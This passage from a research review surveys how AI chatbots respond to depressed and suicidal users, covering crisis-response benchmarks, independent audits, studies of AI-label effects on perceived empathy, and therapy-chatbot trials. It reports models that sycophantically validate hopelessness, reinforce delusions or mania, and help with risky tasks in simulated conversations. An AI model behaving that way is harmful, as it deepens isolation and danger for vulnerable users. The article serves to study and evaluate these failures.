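By contrast, Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in August 2026 that models were not generally safer in apps than through APIs, apart from banners that show crisis resources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to make the comparison. Transluce simulated whole conversations and scored many kinds of behaviour, while Cantor and colleagues sent single questions and recorded only whether the reply was direct.

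The two sets of results are also closer than they first appear. Of the three companies in Transluce's comparison, only Anthropic had a large gap between the API and the app in the study by Cantor and colleagues, with 87.5% direct replies through the API and 68.8% in the app. ChatGPT's figures were 66.7% and 62.5%. Much of the overall gap came from Grok and Llama.

A researcher who tests only the API can therefore misjudge what app users see, in either direction. Most of the studies of longer conversations below have this limitation. A researcher who tests only the app can misjudge what users of other products see, because other companies build mental health services, educational tools and games on the same APIs, and these may lack the original app's protections. Cantor and colleagues expect results for products with their own system prompts to fall between the API and app figures.

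### Earlier messages and the invitation to continue

Tests that use single questions leave out the surrounding conversation. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health*, by Moore and colleagues, tested whether a longer history changes the reply. The researchers wrote ten messages as if from people with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or mania. Some only hinted at danger, for example by following bad news with a factual question that a careful listener would not simply answer. The models received these messages alone or after 50, 100 or more turns from real therapy transcripts.

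Moore and colleagues found that the transcripts improved the replies slightly and that a system prompt summarising professional therapy guidelines improved them greatly. Even with that prompt, GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models responded appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. Five commercial therapy chatbots responded appropriately about 50% of the time, although ten messages per chatbot are too few to rank them.

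So a long conversation history does not necessarily make a model's responses worse. But the history in this test came from a competent therapist, whereas in real use the model writes its own half, and the new message did not follow from that history.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model roughly comparable to GPT-4o mini on academic tests. Forty-three US therapists and trainees played five invented clients, each of whom revealed seven risk factors, one per message. These included hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression and earlier suicidal thoughts. After each reply, the participant marked whether it named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek help, gave a specific resource and invited them to keep talking.

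Nearly all of the 829 replies showed empathy and encouraged the person to seek help. Only 41% gave a specific resource, and 14% invited further discussion. Such invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated probability of an invitation fell from 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. Judd and colleagues describe this as withdrawal, and worry that someone who has just confided in a chatbot could feel dismissed.

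"Withdrawal" describes only part of the pattern, because the model also became more likely to name the risk as the conversation went on, with the odds rising by 62% about every two turns. Each turn also added a risk factor, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the invitations became less common because the danger grew or because the conversation got longer. Comparing these conversations with seven turns about ordinary troubles would have helped separate the two explanations. The finding still matters for perceived empathy, because a rater who scored only warmth would have noticed almost no change.

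### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, looked at what models do once they have recognised a crisis. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 invented conversations about suicide or self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and revised a list of things that a good final reply should do. They gave each item a weight from 1 to 20, and three automated judges voted on whether the reply met it. The score is:

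S = Σ w_i ℓ_i / Σ w_i

Here w_i is the weight of item i, and ℓ_i is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a list gives 20 points for recognising the person's hopelessness, 15 for asking about safety, 15 for naming a crisis service and 10 for not moralising. A reply that does everything except name the service scores 45/60, or 75%.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. The table breaks down the scores by item type.

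| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model on this item |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offer useful resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models showed compassion far more often than they calmed the situation. The very low figure for disclaimers deserves less weight, because the model that drafted the lists was told to include a disclaimer item in every list, and clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply had met that item.

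The study's headline figure is that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every item for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one item about resources. The model could still have offered some help in these conversations, as in the 75% reply above. For example, a reply could suggest calling a friend but leave out the service that the clinician had specified.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete cases. In 94.5% of them, the model had offered some route to human help, and in 77.0% it had named a crisis line or emergency service. The remaining 5.5% contained no route. Because incomplete cases made up 35.3% of the conversations in which the model had recognised the crisis, that would be about 2% of all such conversations. In 12.5% of the cases examined, the model had mentioned a route earlier but left it out of the final reply, the only one that the judges scored.

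The models' judgements of what was missing often differed from the clinicians'. Rein and colleagues showed each model its own reply beside one that met a missed item, and asked which was better without saying what the item was. The models usually chose their own reply, but when given the item, they nearly always identified the reply that met it. Missed items that followed this pattern accounted for 85.0% of the lost points, so inability to recognise the requested behaviour explains little of the shortfall. Models may still have difficulty producing that behaviour without a reminder.

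Some of these preferences may be reasonable. Zuromski and colleagues describe interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. A referral is still necessary when someone may be in immediate danger. But including one doesn't show that the person got help, and a single phone number with an offer to keep talking may be better than a long list of numbers.

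Longer replies to the same conversation also tended to score higher (correlation 0.43), and adjusting for length moved Muse Spark 1.2 from first place to seventh. The clinicians' own answers scored 98.7%, but they wrote them with the list in front of them, so this is not a fair estimate of how people would do. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that the total score matches clinicians' overall judgment of a reply.

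### When support feeds the depression

A reply can also do harm by fitting the user's state of mind too well. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in depression. A user says that they are worthless and that nothing will change. The chatbot agrees or says it is understandable to avoid people. The user feels understood, withdraws further and comes back more hopeless, and the chatbot validates that too. Each reply might get a good empathy rating if judged separately.

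To look for such loops, the researchers created 30 simulated users by combining five conditions, including depression, with six things a user might want, such as agreement, reassurance or permission to do something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three conversations with each of nine models, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. An automated judge scored every turn on 13 dimensions, including sycophancy, encouragement of avoidance and response to self-harm.

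Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on. It was most common with users who had psychosis or mania. With depressed users, it occurred at an intermediate rate and rose more gradually. Some of the most worrying replies came when depressed users presented their suffering as admirable or as part of who they were. Newer models were generally safer, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk scores and Grok 4 the highest.

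The rise over time may have occurred because the models became less careful as they adapted to the user, because the simulated user pushed harder, or for some other reason. The researchers had designed the simulated users to probe for weaknesses, and a conversation could end early once the simulator flagged one. Replaying the same late messages in a new conversation would help distinguish the first two explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good result also came from conversations in which another copy of the same model played the user, although a judge from a different company gave similar scores (correlation 0.9).

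Weilnhammer and colleagues accessed what they call consumer chatbots through an API service, so they didn't test the apps' own protections. In the preprint, one psychiatrist checked the judge's scores. The version in *Nature Medicine*, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), includes a validation study with a group of clinicians.

These results can be consistent with those of Judd and colleagues, even though their model stopped inviting users to talk and the models here went along with users too readily. Different models may respond differently, or one model may do both, retreating to standard referrals when someone lists clear risk factors but continuing to agree when the danger lies in a belief that sounds like ordinary sadness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests by the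 company Mpathic, where models generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases. Fifty clinicians designed the 300 role plays about suicide used in the tests, each 10 to 15 turns long.

### What developers contribute

In September 2026 OpenAI published its own test, MentalHealthBench, which it says more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped to develop (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). OpenAI says most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. MentalHealthBench also covers ordinary stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. This wider range is welcome, since most people who feel low are not in immediate danger. But OpenAI is testing its own kind of product by a standard it helped to set, a practice that Zuromski and colleagues criticise across the industry.

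Transluce's evaluation is more independent, although it relied on agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies supplied anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and check the 14 behaviours it measured.

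Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models connected users with human support more often than older ones did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of relevant conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task and helped complete it. The older models were available only through the API by the time of the audit, so their figures may not match what people saw in the apps.

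### Simulated users and real ones

Simulations let researchers test dangerous situations without exposing anyone to harm. Researchers can also present the same simulated user to every model, which is impossible with real people. Otherwise, a chatbot might look safer only because its users had milder problems.

The percentages from these tests do not show how often chatbots fail in everyday use. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult cases, and Weilnhammer and colleagues gave theirs a specific goal. Clinicians wrote the messages in *DistressBench* in advance, so the user's messages could not respond to the model's replies. Real users also change the subject, leave for days or mention the most important fact in passing. Zuromski and colleagues found that chatbots handle indirect and gradual disclosures much worse than clear ones, so tests that use only clear statements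 may be too easy in that respect, even if they are too hard in others.

Rare failures matter because chatbots have so many users. OpenAI says more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week. A serious failure that affected one in 100,000 of them would reach more than 10,000 people, but a test with a few hundred conversations would probably miss it.

Records of real conversations avoid these problems but have others. Chin and colleagues found their exchanges by searching for words such as "depress" and "sad", a method that misses people who write only that they can't get up. To protect users' privacy, they looked only at single exchanges, so they could not tell whether a kind reply helped.

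No audit described here measured what happened to people afterwards. Zuromski and colleagues found no research that followed young chatbot users over time to see whether the conversations changed their risk of suicide or made them more likely to seek help. They warn that a chatbot might delay treatment if it feels helpful.

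## Recipients and patients: AI labels, simulated empathy and symptom trials

People who confide in a chatbot usually know that a machine is answering. The raters in the blinded comparisons did not know this, so their scores do not reflect the effect of that knowledge.

### What the AI label changes

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separated the effect of a reply's wording from that of its supposed source. According to Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht's *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from either a model or another person. The researchers also varied the label, so some participants read a model's reply believing a person had written it, and others read a person's reply believing it came from AI.

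A model's reply made people feel more heard than a reply from an untrained person, but the AI label made them feel less heard. The two effects were similar in size, according to USC (2024), the researchers' university. If the effects simply add up, they can be written as:

H = H₀ + aW − bL

People tend to feel more heard by a reply when a model wrote it, but less heard when it is labelled as AI. If these two effects are about equal in size, a correctly labelled model reply makes people feel about as heard as a correctly labelled human one. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes this result, with people feeling equally heard by either source when the labels were accurate. Blinded comparisons measure only the effect of who wrote the reply, whereas chatbot users also experience the effect of knowing it came from an AI.

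In the study by Yin and colleagues, the penalty was smaller among people with a more positive view of AI, so it may shrink as chatbots become familiar. The model's replies also left people more hopeful and less distressed. These replies offered more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions than the human ones, unlike the advice-heavy replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues analysed.

Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of the same penalty from nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. The AI label also made identical model-written messages seem less supportive and less authentic. Wenger and colleagues note that even messages labelled as human seemed less empathic to people who suspected the author had edited them with AI.

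*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that advice labelled as human scored higher for empathy than advice labelled as AI, with a standardized mean difference of 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.42). The difference was almost as large (0.26) when the label credited a human and AI together. A therapist who admits to drafting messages with a chatbot may therefore lose some of the benefit. But 0.27 is much smaller than the 0.87 advantage that Howcroft and colleagues found in blinded comparisons, so the label won't necessarily cancel the whole advantage in every setting.

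One explanation, in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), is that human empathy helps the recipient predict future care. A friend who listens carefully tonight is likely to care next week too. Empathy is less predictive when it takes little effort or is automated. A chatbot may answer next week as well, but it won't notice that someone has stopped coming to work.

Neither Yin's team nor Rubin's studied depression in particular. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a label experiment with scenarios about depression and anxiety, but the raters were a small group of trainee therapists. Depressed people could react to the label more negatively or more positively than others do. Someone who expects rejection might find kind words from a machine worthless, while someone who feels like a burden might find them easier to accept.

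### When people can choose

In three studies, Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine themselves in situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. Participants chose whether a human or an AI would comfort them by picking from decks marked "HUMAN" and "AI". They then read a reply that really came from the source they had chosen and rated it on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies in the first two studies.

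| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Human deck chosen | Model's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (overall quality) |
| 196 students | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 (empathy) |
| 195 students | Highly rated writers and trained crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 (empathy) |

People preferred human replies but rated the model's higher, even though every label was accurate. The model's lead in ratings almost disappeared against better human writers, much as it narrowed in the blinded comparisons when therapists had time to write.

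Letting participants choose AI may have raised the model's ratings. They saw a model's reply only after asking for one, so the ratings come from moments when AI seemed acceptable to them. Thirteen people in the third study never chose AI and so never rated it. Yin and colleagues assigned replies at random, which may be why the model was not rated higher in their study when replies were labeled accurately.

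The preference for humans was also mild. In the first study, a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. In a fourth study, which came closer to real support, 148 people described six experiences of their own and chose who should reply to each. Wenger and colleagues report the same split between choices and ratings across their samples. According to *AI-Generated Empathy*, people tend to prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

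### What psychiatric patients ask for

In *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, Lo, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked young people at psychiatric outpatient clinics in Hong Kong what they would most want from a chatbot. The 511 patients had a range of conditions and an average age of about 15, and 42 of them wrote a comment.

| Most wanted feature | Comments |
|---|---|
| Available immediately, day and night | 18 |
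| Private and non-judgmental | 12 |
| Empathy in natural Hong Kong Cantonese | 8 |
| Practical psychological guidance | 4 |

These comments are too few and too brief to represent all the patients, but more than twice as many patients asked for constant access as for empathy. Of the 65 patients who said what stopped them from telling others about emotional difficulties, 22 mentioned privacy, 16 mentioned fear of judgment and 8 mentioned not wanting to burden people. A chatbot might ease the last two worries because it isn't a person.

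The patients with more depressive symptoms may have the most to gain from this. Those who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 were less inclined to seek help (12.4 against 15.4 on a 28-point scale) and reported more stigma about their own mental health. Lo and colleagues report in their abstract that 66.2% of all the patients had used general-purpose chatbots for emotional concerns. The share who confided in one may be lower, because the results section gives the same figure for use of such chatbots without mentioning emotional concerns, and more than half of the users had had fewer than ten conversations.

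The researchers then worked with eight clinicians and ten adults with diagnosed major depression to build CARES-MDD, a Cantonese chatbot based mainly on cognitive behavioural therapy. All 18 tried it in supervised sessions and rated it from 1 to 10 in seven areas. Empathy and understanding of Cantonese, rated as one area, had one of the highest median scores. However, the published ratings combine patients and clinicians, and the patients were judging something they had helped to design. Pacing had the lowest median, but that question asked how long the treatment should last, which a score from 1 to 10 can't express.

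The participants' comments are more useful. They liked having a private place to unburden themselves, and they found the chatbot more helpful when it acknowledged their distress and clarified the problem before trying to change their thinking. Getting past superficial advice took at least five exchanges. Questions meant to test a belief could feel demanding, and sometimes "fake", when the person wasn't ready for them. The chatbot also had trouble going back to just listening.

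These comments suggest that asking more questions may not always help. "How long has it been like this?" is easy to answer and gives the chatbot useful information about the problem. "What is the evidence that you ruin everything?" is much harder to answer for someone who is exhausted, even if it would be a good question a few minutes later.

Participants also disliked the safety system, which suspended the conversation and displayed crisis lines when it detected certain words. It sometimes reacted to a Cantonese exclamation that mentions death but means roughly "oh no". Some participants said that continued empathy might have helped more than the interruption. Yet they wanted clinicians to monitor the conversations, as long as they could use pseudonyms and keep intimate details from their own psychiatrists. The study excluded people at acute risk of suicide, who might judge the interruptions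 differently.

### False expectations

Ferrario and colleagues, who described how robust models should respond to depressed people's language, also object to what they call humanization, which is designing a chatbot to simulate human traits such as humour or compassion, for example by giving it a therapist's persona, informal language or emojis. It differs from anthropomorphism, which is a user's own tendency to see human traits in a machine.

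They argue that empathy requires understanding what another person is going through. Language models, they say, calculate likely next words without understanding the person's message, so what is called "empathy" in a model is something different. A therapist's empathy is also part of a professional role. Therapists must be truthful, be able to justify what they say and follow rules of conduct, and they can be disciplined if they don't. A chatbot can sound like a therapist without having any of these duties. Ferrario and colleagues call this the normativity gap.

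A depressed user who takes the chatbot's wording as real care may come to expect warmth and acceptance. If the chatbot then misjudges the situation, the user may see its answer as another rejection, which could reinforce their negative beliefs and isolation. It would also be hard to hold anyone responsible, because there is no agreed measure of whether a reply was empathic enough. Ferrario and colleagues don't think psychiatrists should take full responsibility, because they are unlikely to understand the technology in depth.

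The claim about understanding is the most disputed step. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) tested how well several models identify the emotion that a described situation would cause. GPT-4o scored 80%, compared with 71% for psychology students, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet (73%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (71%) scored about the same as the students. On a questionnaire about their own empathic feelings, the best model scored 14 and undergraduates about 44, but this measures only how the models describe themselves. The emotion test shows that models can identify feelings from a description, though Ferrario and colleagues could reply that correct answers don't amount to understanding.

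Chatbots can endanger depressed users whichever side of that dispute is right. A model that understood emotions could still miss a fact the user had left out, and its kind tone could still lead the user to trust it too much. Legislators could also close the gap in responsibility by imposing duties on the company that runs a chatbot, whether or not the model understands emotions.

### The case for expressed empathy

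*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines whether recipients feel understood and cared for, and whether this improves their lives. It deliberately leaves aside whether AI can have empathy. A chatbot doesn't tire of a sad story or avoid strangers, and people often disclose more to a machine because they worry less about being judged. Someone who is awake with a hopeless thought and unwilling to wake a friend may have only simulated empathy available.

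People can also feel cared for by an AI while knowing what it is, as some ChatGPT users did. "It felt good, even though I wasn't talking to a human," one man said in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*. Inzlicht and colleagues compare this to becoming absorbed in a fictional character's life. *Tool or Companion?* discusses how users can instead come to interpret simulated empathy as genuine.

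Much of their direct evidence is thin, including the study by Ayers and colleagues, in which the raters were not the patients, and their own informal tests of ChatGPT. They acknowledge this and call for research on recipients. They also warn, among other risks, that people used to tireless empathy may start to find human friends disappointing and that a chatbot may validate selfish or harmful behaviour. They consider it dishonest to deploy empathic AI without telling users that it is AI.

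Ferrario and colleagues want sessions to begin with a disclaimer and a short conversation about the system's limits, repeated from time to time. The label experiments suggest that reminding people a machine is answering can make its support feel less empathic. That might be acceptable if it prevents overtrust, but a label can reduce perceived empathy without changing what people expect the chatbot to do for them.

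Experiments can settle several parts of this disagreement.

| Empirical question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Do recipients feel heard by a model? | Yes. With accurate labels, they felt about as heard as after a reply from an untrained person (Yin and colleagues) |
| Do people need to believe that the writer made an effort? | Perceived effort went with feeling heard, but people rated the model's replies as more effortful than the human ones (Wenger and colleagues) |
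| Do disclaimers prevent false expectations? | AI labels lower perceived empathy, but these experiments did not test expectations |
| Does constant empathy make human support seem worse? | Single replies can't show this, so researchers would need to follow users for months |

Data alone can't settle whether it is wrong to design a machine that sounds as if it cares, or who should be held responsible for its mistakes. Recipients' feelings don't determine how valuable the empathy is, either. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* points out that therapy can be valuable even for people who avoid it because they distrust psychologists. By the same reasoning, neither the label penalty nor a high rating proves whether a chatbot's support helps.

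### Therabot and the therapeutic alliance

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, tested whether Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on a specially trained language model, reduced symptoms. They recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. After screening, they grouped participants by whether they had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waitlist.

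Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than being on a waiting list did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports 106 participants, probably counting only those who used the chatbot. People who answer an advertisement for such a trial may be more open to AI than most patients, and Yin and colleagues found a smaller label penalty among those who are more open to it.

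Dartmouth also reports that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree comparable to working with a mental health professional. This finding concerns the therapeutic or working alliance, which *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms* describes as the cooperative and emotionally connected relationship between client and therapist. The alliance is broader than perceived empathy, since a client might find a therapist very kind but disagree with them about what the sessions are for. The trial had no group treated by human therapists, so the comparison with professionals must rely on figures from outside the trial.

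High alliance scores don't require a modern language model. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, surveyed 1,205 users of the Wysa app who had symptoms of depression or anxiety. Within five days of installing the app, these users rated the alliance at 3.64 out of 5 on average, and their emotional bond with the chatbot at 3.98. The average alliance score was higher three days later, but only 226 people answered again, and those who disliked the app had probably left. Some of the researchers worked for Wysa.

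Ratings can be even higher in small studies of newer models. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, users gave a GPT-4 chatbot about 8.7 out of 10 for empathy, and none reported feeling misunderstood. Without a comparison group, such scores don't show whether the conversations improved anyone's depression.

### Trials with other comparisons

A waitlist is an easy comparison to beat because the people on it get nothing. Some trials have instead given the comparison group something to read or another chatbot to talk to.

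| Trial | Chatbot | Compared with | Standardized mean difference for depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| College students, 2 weeks | Woebot | Information only | About 0.44 |
| 83 university students, 4 weeks | Therapy chatbot | Self-help reading | 0.6 to 0.8 (range includes anxiety) |
| 147 adults, 3 weeks | Solution-focused AI therapy | Questionnaires only | 0.47 |
| Same trial | ChatGPT | Questionnaires only | 0.44 |
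| Same trial | Solution-focused AI therapy | ChatGPT | 0.03 (not significant) |

The first row comes from *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a 2025 review of 14 studies that found consistent short-term drops in depressive symptoms but mixed results for anxiety. The second comes from *Artificial intelligence as a predictive tool for mental health status*, a review also from 2025. Both results favour chatbots over reading, but empathy may not be the reason, since a conversation differs from a text in many other ways.

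The last three rows come from Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They tested ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps towards their goals. Forty-four people were to complete three sessions a week with it. Another 60 were to talk to ChatGPT three times a week about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. The remaining 43 only filled in questionnaires.

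Scores on the PHQ-9 fell significantly more in both chatbot groups than in the questionnaire group, and the therapy app did no better than ChatGPT. But the differences on a second depression scale were smaller (0.25 for ChatMind and 0.12 for ChatGPT) and not significant. The differences in anxiety and well-being were not significant either.

The PHQ-9 result for ChatMind is also less certain than it looks. The researchers had planned eight tests of the app and a correction for multiple tests. They treated the ChatGPT group's result as exploratory and did not correct it. The published P value of .01 for ChatMind appears to be uncorrected too, because it is what the ChatGPT result would imply for a one-sided test of this size. The correction multiplies the smallest of the eight P values by eight, which would give about .08.

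The two chatbots may differ in effectiveness despite the tie, because with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.4 in either direction. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with about 62% of the ChatGPT group, so ChatMind may have had less chance to work. No participant was in psychiatric treatment when the trial began. All of them knew which group they were in, so those who got only questionnaires may have reported less improvement out of disappointment.

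Most earlier trials tested older kinds of chatbot, so pooling them doesn't solve the problem. Kuta and colleagues note that even a 2025 meta-analysis on young people included only three studies of generative chatbots.

### Does empathy produce the improvement?

None of these trials shows that perceived empathy made people less depressed. Kuta and colleagues asked participants about their attitude to AI but did not measure how empathic they found either chatbot. In the Therabot trial, people on the waitlist had no chatbot to rate.

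People who got Therabot also got therapy techniques, regular prompts, replies to their messages, and a reason to expect improvement. The waitlist group got none of these. Suppose PHQ-9 scores fell by six points with a chatbot and two points on a waitlist. The extra four points would be the effect of the whole package, and no one could tell from the trial how much came from kindness and how much from advice about getting out of bed.

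A correlation between perceived empathy and improvement within the chatbot group wouldn't show that the empathy helped, although it may have. People who are already getting better may remember the conversations more kindly, and people with milder depression may find it easier both to feel understood and to recover. Researchers could rule out the first explanation by measuring perceived empathy before symptoms change, but not the second.

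A better trial would randomly assign depressed patients to a warm or a neutral version of the same chatbot. Both versions would use the same model, therapy exercises and safety rules, and write replies of similar length. Both might ask someone who can barely get out of bed, "What is one thing you could manage this morning?", but only the warm version would first say, "That sounds exhausting." The neutral version would still be polite, because a cold chatbot could harm patients and make the warm one look helpful by comparison. Participants in both groups would know they were talking to AI, as they would in ordinary use.

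After the first week, researchers would ask patients how understood they felt, to check that they experienced the two versions differently. They would measure depression over the following weeks and months, partly through interviews by clinicians who didn't know which version each patient had used. Adding two more groups, who would use warm and neutral versions without the therapy exercises, would show whether empathy helps by itself or only makes the exercises work better.

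Such a trial would need to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a standardized mean difference d between two groups, the number of people in each is approximately:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

If warmth accounted for half of the 0.47 difference between ChatMind and questionnaires, d would be 0.235, and a trial would need about 284 people per group to detect it. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would require about 392 per group, before allowing for dropouts. Kuta and colleagues had between 43 and 60 people per group.

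Even if a randomized trial showed that warm wording reduced depression, the reason would remain uncertain. Warm wording might work by making patients return more often or reveal more about themselves, whether or not they felt understood. Recording how often patients used each version and what they disclosed would help to distinguish these explanations. A further trial could then fix the number of sessions and vary only the warmth.
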